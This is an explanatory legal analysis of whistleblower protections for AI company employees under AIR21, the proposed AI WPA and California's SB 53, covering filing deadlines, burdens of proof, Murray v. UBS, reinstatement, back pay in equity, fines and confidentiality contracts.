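Even if an agency investigates the hazard a worker reported, she has to bring her own case to get her job back. Under AIR21 she must file within 90 days, and her claim stays at the Department of Labor however long it takes. The AI WPA borrows this procedure but lets workers move to federal court if their claims stall. Some of the borrowed rules are poorly suited to the bill, and the 90-day limit could end many AI employees' claims before they find a lawyer.

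### From complaint to final order

A worker can complain to OSHA orally or in writing, in any language. She does not have to prove her case at this stage, but OSHA will dismiss the complaint without investigating unless it alleges four things: she engaged in protected activity, her employer knew or suspected that she had, she suffered an adverse action, and the circumstances suggest that the protected activity contributed to the adverse action.

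It can be hard to show that a large company knew about an employee's report, because the executive who approves a dismissal may never have heard of it. OSHA's investigators can attribute knowledge to the company if a supervisor who knew about the report influenced the decision. They can also infer that everyone knew in a very small workplace, and an AI safety team of eight people might qualify as one.

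The U.S. Code gives the Department of Labor 60 days to investigate and decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe the complaint has merit. If it finds reasonable cause, it issues a preliminary order that can include reinstatement and back pay. Either side then has 30 days to object and request a hearing before an administrative law judge. If neither requests a hearing, the findings become final and no court can review them.

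The judge considers the case afresh, which gives a second chance to workers whose complaints OSHA dismissed, as it did Karlene Petitt's against Delta. OSHA usually takes no part in the hearing, and its file does not automatically become evidence, but each side can demand documents from the other. The losing side can ask the Administrative Review Board to take the case, and the Secretary of Labor can review the board's decision. The loser then has 60 days to appeal to a federal appeals court. The department's order stays in effect during the appeal unless the court suspends it.

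The department is supposed to issue a final order within 120 days of the end of the hearing. Petitt waited four and a half years from her complaint to the judge's decision. AIR21 has no kick-out provision, so she could not take her claim to a federal trial court while she waited. The statute lets a worker ask a court to make the department perform a mandatory duty, such as issuing overdue findings, but the department would still decide the claim.

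A worker who wins can get her job back, with back pay and compensatory damages, and the employer must pay her reasonable legal costs if she asks. If she loses, the department can order her to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees, but only if her complaint was frivolous or brought in bad faith.

### The two burdens of proof

Suppose a mechanic has been late for work four times since January. On March 3 she tells the FAA that her airline signed off on landing gear inspections that nobody carried out. Her manager finds out a week later and complains to a colleague about people who run to the government. On March 24 the airline fires her for lateness.

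The mechanic must first prove that her report was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in the airline's decision. The short gap between the report and the firing supports her claim, and so does the manager's remark. Her lateness may have been the main reason, but that does not defeat her claim if the report also played a part.

The airline can still win if it shows that it would have fired her anyway, but it must do so by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than "more likely than not." It must show what it would have done with a mechanic who had the same attendance record but had reported nothing. It has a strong defense if it fired six other mechanics last year after their fourth late arrival, but it will probably lose if it gave most mechanics with that record a written warning, even if its policy allowed it to fire them.

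The higher standard matters most in close cases. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the airline would have fired the mechanic for lateness alone. Under many employment laws she would lose, because she would have to prove that she would have kept her job if she had not made the report. Under AIR21 she would win, because a 60 percent chance is not clear and convincing evidence.

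An AI company might attribute a dismissal to something other than the employee's report, such as a reorganization. If it dissolved a safety team of ten and dismissed everyone, it could argue that the researcher who had reported a hazard would have lost her job anyway. That argument would be much weaker if the company had found new positions for the other nine.

### Murray v. UBS

Congress took these burdens of proof from the 1989 whistleblower law for federal employees. Earlier decisions had required those employees to prove that their disclosure was a "significant" or "predominant" factor in the action taken against them, and Congress wanted an easier test. Half a dozen later statutes borrow the burdens from AIR21 by reference, according to *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Anand, Karlan and colleagues, 2025). A ruling under one of these statutes therefore usually affects the others,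 and the most important recent ruling came from a case about a bank.

Trevor Murray researched commercial mortgage-backed securities, investments backed by loans on business property, for clients of UBS. Securities rules required his reports to be independent. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his reports. The supervisor, who had recently given him a strong review, recommended that UBS either dismiss him or move him to the trading desk, where the independence rules would not apply. The desk did not want him, and UBS fired him. A jury awarded him $903,300 under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

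In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that Murray did not have to show that his supervisor bore him ill will. UBS had argued that he had no evidence of it. An employer that treats a worker worse because of a protected report has retaliated, even if it bears the worker no ill will. Workers can use evidence of hostility to prove that a report contributed to a firing, but they can also prove it in other ways.

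This should help AI employees, whose managers may retaliate with good intentions. Suppose a manager moves a researcher off model evaluations because her reports are causing friction with the product team, and sincerely thinks she will be happier elsewhere. If the new job is worse, she can have a claim.

Murray's case then returned to the appeals court, which had not yet considered another of UBS's objections. The trial judge had told the jury that a report was a contributing factor if it "tended to affect in any way" UBS's decision. In the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), two of the three judges held that this was too broad, because a jury might think it was enough that whistleblowing generally gets people fired, or might count an effect that made the firing no more likely, such as UBS consulting a lawyer first. The ruling threw out the verdict and a $1.77 million award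 for Murray's legal bills, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

Judge Myrna Pérez, dissenting, thought that no reasonable juror would have misunderstood the instruction this way. She seems right about this jury, which had sent the trial judge a note asking whose part in the decision counted. Jurors thinking about whistleblowers in general would have had no reason to ask. The majority's definition, that the report must have helped cause the firing, is harder to criticize, and it would make little difference to a worker with evidence like the mechanic's. The ruling hurt Murray mostly through delay, since he lost his verdict 13 years after UBS fired him.

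Murray asked the Supreme Court to take the case again. His lawyers, Anand and colleagues, argued that eight other appeals courts used the definition that the Second Circuit had rejected. UBS answered in its *Brief in Opposition* (2025) that a contributing factor must have "a share in bringing about" the adverse action, a phrase from the Supreme Court's earlier opinion. On November 24, 2025, the court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025).

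The definition of a contributing factor therefore still depends on where a worker sues. The Second Circuit's narrower definition applies in New York, while the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has used the broader wording. OSHA's guidance, revised in April 2026, still defines a contributing factor as one that "in any way affects the outcome of a decision," but omits "tends to."

### The AI WPA's route to court

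The U.S. Senate text borrows AIR21's procedure and adds a kick-out provision. If the Department of Labor has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the worker did not cause the delay in bad faith, she can sue in federal court and have a jury decide her case. Under this provision, Petitt could have sued about six months after she complained.

Nearly every contested case would qualify. OSHA has 60 days to investigate, the parties have 30 days to object, and the department has 120 days after the hearing to decide. These periods total 210 days, not counting the hearing, so the department could meet every deadline and still take more than 180 days.

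A worker could lose the right to sue by failing to object to a dismissal in time. If OSHA dismisses her complaint on day 60 and she does not object by day 90, the dismissal becomes final, and she can no longer argue that the department has failed to decide. She would have to request a hearing to preserve her claim, even if she planned to go to court as soon as she could.

The bill also does not specify the burdens of proof in court. It applies AIR21's burdens to "a complaint filed with the Secretary of Labor," and its section on court actions covers only juries and time limits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act expressly applies AIR21's burdens to court actions. Under the bill, an AI company could argue that a worker who sues must meet the heavier burden of proving that she would have kept her job if she had not made the report. A judge might well reject this argument because it would punish her for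 the Labor Department's delay, but it is good enough that a company's lawyers would make it. Congress could prevent it by adding one sentence to the bill. Gitau and colleagues praise the bill's burdens of proof without mentioning this problem.

### Ninety days or six years

The bill's statute of limitations, as listed by Gitau and colleagues, appears to give workers years to act. A worker may not sue more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after she learned or should have learned the important facts, and in no case after ten years.

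But these limits apply only to the court action, and a worker can go to court only after complaining to the Department of Labor. That complaint follows the "rules and procedures" of section 42121(b), which include AIR21's 90-day deadline. The bill changes AIR21's rule on who receives notice of a complaint, but not the deadline.

Suppose an AI company fires a researcher on March 1 and tells her it is cutting costs. In September a former colleague shows her messages in which executives discussed firing her over a report she made. The three-year period for suing has barely begun because she learned the important facts only a few days ago, but her deadline for complaining to the Department of Labor was May 30. She has lost her claim unless the department excuses the delay, which it does only in limited circumstances.

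A worker could argue that Congress must have meant the longer periods to apply throughout, because a three-year period that starts when she discovers the facts makes little sense if everyone who sues has already complained within 90 days. This is a reasonable argument about the sponsors' intent, but it is hard to reconcile with the text. OSHA already applies a 90-day limit under the Anti-Money Laundering Act, which borrows section 42121(b) in similar words.

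The drafters probably combined two existing laws. The six-, three- and ten-year limits match those in the Dodd-Frank Act, which lets whistleblowers go straight to court. The requirement to complain to the department first, and the right to sue if it hasn't ruled within 180 days, match the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but that act also gives whistleblowers only 180 days to file a complaint.

The bill's longer time limits are ambiguous. The bill bars a suit after six years "or" after three years from discovery, so on a literal reading the worker can no longer sue once either period ends. Gitau and colleagues interpret the bill as giving the worker until the later deadline. Their reading is probably better, because the ten-year cap would otherwise have no effect, but the drafters should make it explicit.

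The most useful fix would be to add a deadline for the labor complaint to the bill. A deadline of one year from when the worker learned the important facts would protect the researcher in this example, and companies would still hear about most claims while the evidence was fresh. Until Congress does this, a fired AI employee should assume that she has 90 days to file.

### Going back to work during the case

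AIR21's preliminary order is supposed to return a worker to her job while the case continues. An employer's objection suspends the other parts of the order but not reinstatement. The Supreme Court approved a similar rule for truck drivers in *Brock v. Roadway Express* (1987), provided that the employer first learned the substance of the evidence and could respond, two safeguards that AIR21 also includes.

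The statute is less clear about what happens if the employer refuses to take her back. It lets the Department of Labor and the worker sue to enforce "an order issued under paragraph (3)." Paragraph (3) covers final orders, but preliminary orders are issued under paragraph (2), so the employer can argue that this provision doesn't cover them. The worker can reply that a preliminary order provides the relief described in paragraph (3), and that Congress would not have kept reinstatement in force during an objection if employers could ignore it.

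Courts have not settled whether they can enforce preliminary reinstatement orders. In *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006), a Sarbanes-Oxley case, the Second Circuit threw out a court order enforcing a preliminary reinstatement. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons, and only one thought the statute gave courts no power to enforce preliminary reinstatement orders.

The same dispute would arise under the AI WPA, which adopts the same procedure and adds nothing about enforcement. An AI company with a large legal budget could refuse to reinstate a researcher and spend months arguing that no court could force it to. By the time she won, she might have taken another job, or her team might be working on a different model.

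Gitau and colleagues propose borrowing a California rule that lets the state's Labor Commissioner ask a court for an injunction once there is reasonable cause to believe an employer has broken the law. They say the bill provides relief only after a worker wins, but they overlook the preliminary order that the bill takes from AIR21. Their proposal would still help, because an employer that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court. Congress could also state that courts may enforce preliminary orders.

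Delay is especially damaging for employees on work visas. A worker with an H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. Even a prompt OSHA investigation could take that long. Gitau and colleagues would let workers who credibly show that retaliation has put their status at risk stay and work for up to two years, renewable while their complaint is pending. They rightly tie this protection to filing a complaint, because winning later does little for a worker who has already had to leave.

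### Suing under SB 53

A covered employee under SB 53 can go straight to a California court. The act uses the same burdens of proof as AIR21 and, unlike the AI WPA, expressly applies them to court actions. She can also recover her legal fees if she wins.

The employee's main advantage is that she can ask the court for a temporary injunction without waiting for an agency to act. She must show reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the act. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would discourage her colleagues from asserting their own rights. An appeal does not suspend the injunction, but the company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

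| | AIR21 | AI WPA | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First step | Labor Department complaint within 90 days | Labor Department complaint, apparently within 90 days | Lawsuit |
| Federal trial court if the department is slow | No | Yes, after 180 days | Not applicable |
| AIR21's burdens in court | Not applicable | Unclear | Yes |
| Help before the case ends | Preliminary reinstatement, possibly unenforceable | The same | Injunction |
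| Back pay | Single | Double, with interest | No amount specified |

SB 53's monetary remedies are smaller because they do not include double back pay. An employee covered by both laws might therefore want to use both. She could ask a California court for an injunction and file a federal complaint within 90 days to preserve her claim to larger damages.

### Double back pay and unvested equity

Double back pay may be worth less at an AI company than it sounds, because much of an employee's pay there is equity (shares or similar interests in the company) that she earns over several years. When she leaves, she usually loses any "unvested" equity, meaning equity she has not yet earned. According to employee-reported figures cited by Gitau and colleagues, the median engineer at Anthropic receives about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity.

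A hypothetical researcher has a salary of $275,000 and equity that vests at $275,000 a year. Her company fires her with three years of vesting left, so she loses $825,000 in unvested equity. She wins her case two years later. This example assumes that the share price has not changed and ignores taxes and interest.

Courts normally reduce a worker's back pay by what she earned elsewhere. The table shows her award both if she found no other work and if she immediately took a job with the same salary but no equity.

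| | No new job | New job, same salary, no equity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her loss over the two years | $1.1 million | $550,000 |
| Double back pay if only salary counts | $1.1 million | $0 |
| Double back pay if equity counts | $2.2 million | $1.1 million |

The second column is probably more typical, because AI researchers can often find work quickly. If back pay includes only salary, the researcher has none to double, although the firing has already cost her half a million dollars.

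She could still ask for the lost equity as compensatory damages, which the bill does not double. Reinstatement could restore the third year's vesting, worth another $275,000. If she did not return, she would have to ask for that money under the bill's provision for "any other appropriate remedy."

Courts have sometimes awarded lost equity in employment cases but have also called such losses speculative. Gitau and colleagues cite a California decision, *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, which held that stock options are not "wages." That case would not control the meaning of back pay in a federal statute, but a company would cite it. The amendment by Gitau and colleagues would define back pay to include "equity or equity-like compensation."

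The amendment should also specify when courts value the shares. If the price tripled during the case, the equity that would have vested over the two years would be worth $1.65 million instead of $550,000. A company whose shares rarely trade could also dispute the price. One solution is to let the worker choose between the shares and their value on the day she wins.

### Fines and a presumption of retaliation

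Even a doubled award may not deter a very large company. Gitau and colleagues compare a $600,000 payout with the $6 billion a year that an AI company might spend on stock compensation, 10,000 times as much. They would let the Department of Labor fine a company up to 1 percent of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. They would also allow fines of up to $10,000 for individuals, and prison for those who retaliate knowingly and willfully.

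In May 2024, Congress gave the FAA the more modest power to fine employers that disobey final orders. An airline that illegally fires a mechanic and then obeys the order to rehire her does not owe this fine. The fine therefore makes orders more effective but does little to discourage retaliation.

The AI WPA seems to import even this rule by accident. Read literally, the bill would have the Secretary of Labor consult the head of the FAA about an AI company that ignored an order. The FAA would have no sensible role, so Congress should either name another agency or let the Department of Labor impose the fine.

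A fine based on revenue suits a frontier developer better than some of the other employers the bill covers. A hospital system with $5 billion in revenue could face the same $50 million maximum for firing a technician who complained about a diagnostic model. The department could impose a smaller fine, but a list of factors to consider, such as how serious the retaliation was and whether executives approved it, would make the amounts more predictable.

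Gitau and colleagues also want courts to presume retaliation if an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of her report, as California does in some cases. The employer could rebut the presumption, but it would help a worker whose only evidence is that she was fired soon after her report.

The presumption of retaliation needs rewording because it applies to an action "prohibited under subsection (a)" of the bill. That subsection prohibits only retaliation, so a worker would have to prove retaliation before a court could presume it. Replacing the phrase with "any adverse action" would fix this.

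The federal employees' law offers an alternative without a fixed cutoff. An employee can prove that her disclosure was a contributing factor by showing that the official knew about it and acted soon enough afterward for a reasonable person to see a connection. In *Murray*, the Second Circuit cited this rule as a reason to treat the federal employees' law as broader than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which lacks it. Adding the rule to the AI WPA would help workers more than a 90-day presumption if a company waited until day 91 to retaliate.

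### Contracts that keep employees quiet

AIR21 does not mention confidentiality agreements, waivers or arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. Leaving out arbitration matters less in aviation than it would elsewhere, because AIR21 claims go to the Department of Labor anyway. The department must also approve any settlement reached while a case is before it, so it can reject terms that would silence the worker.

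The AI WPA lets workers go to court and provides that no contract, policy or condition of employment, including an agreement to arbitrate before suing, can waive or alter their rights. A researcher who signed away her right to sue when she joined the company could still sue.

This protects a researcher who has already made a report and knows her rights. It does less for one who stays silent because her contract bars her from disclosing confidential information to "any third party," even though a court would not have enforced the contract against her. The exit agreements that OpenAI promised in 2024 not to enforce raised the same concern.

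Gitau and colleagues would make it illegal to impede or discourage a protected report, including through a contract that a reader "could reasonably" understand as forbidding one. They model this on Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which bars companies from obstructing communications with the agency. The SEC can enforce its rule even if nobody has tried to report anything. The AI WPA has no comparable agency, and a researcher too worried about her contract to report is unlikely to sue over it. The Department of Labor would need the power to act against such contracts on its own initiative. Congress could also require every confidentiality agreement to state that it does not restrict protected reports.

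SB 53 already forbids some of these contracts. A frontier developer may not adopt or enforce a contract or policy that prevents a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 to the recipients the law lists. It also may not enter into a contract that prevents her from making reports protected by section 1102.5. These bans apply even if no one has made a report, but they protect only people who meet California's narrow definition of a covered employee.

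Trade secret law is a separate problem, because a company can sue over stolen secrets without relying on a contract. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives workers immunity from federal and state trade secret claims when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate "a suspected violation of law."

An engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law may therefore have no immunity for disclosing trade secrets. Suppose she gives a federal agency test results showing that an unreleased model can help make a nerve agent, and she knows that no law prohibits her company from releasing it. The AI WPA would protect her from retaliation if the company had failed to respond appropriately. But the results may be trade secrets, and she was not reporting a suspected violation of law.

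This gap could allow the company to sue her for disclosing its secrets. The company could also argue that she has no protection from retaliation, because the AI WPA covers only a "lawful act" of providing information. A court should be reluctant to accept that argument, since it would leave employees unable to support many reports of danger with evidence. Congress could remove both risks by extending the trade secret immunity to every report that the AI WPA protects.
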